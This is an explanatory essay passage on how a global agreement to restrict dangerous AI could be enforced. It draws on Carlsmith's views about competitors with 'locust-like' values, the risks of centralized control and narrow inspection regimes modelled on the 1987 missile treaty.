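An agreement that included everyone would remove the problem of outside rivals, but somebody would have to enforce it. The commenter who expected dangerous AI to reach personal computers thought a lasting ban might require governments to confiscate powerful computers, block encrypted internet traffic and inspect one another's secret military sites. The commenter doubted that they would ever go so far.

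Carlsmith considers the same problem over a much longer period. Since nobody can bargain with a competitor that has locust-like values, the others would have to prevent it from arising or growing strong. They might ban creating such AI, or limit reproduction, new technology, armies and space settlement. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

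The enforcers would need to foresee which competitors could become dangerous and avoid splitting into rival factions. Carlsmith warns that people who want more central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. The version they get could be totalitarian, or merely stagnant and incompetent, like a guild that keeps out anyone with a better method. If the enforcers had automated police and didn't need anyone's work, their subjects would have little chance of removing them.

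Competition without limits might also be less bleak than it sounds. Even locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks any mind that can do this might be conscious, though he doesn't want to rely on that. When someone in his audience suggested banning only locust-like values, he agreed that the problem would be smaller if such a narrow ban were enough.

Narrow limits would also need less powerful enforcers. An agency that counted chips or measured gases in the air would know much less about people's lives than one that decided which jobs AI could do or which values it could have. Countries could inspect each other without creating a world police force, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 missile treaty. But that treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Carlsmith thinks the best futures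 would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts, despite the many risks.
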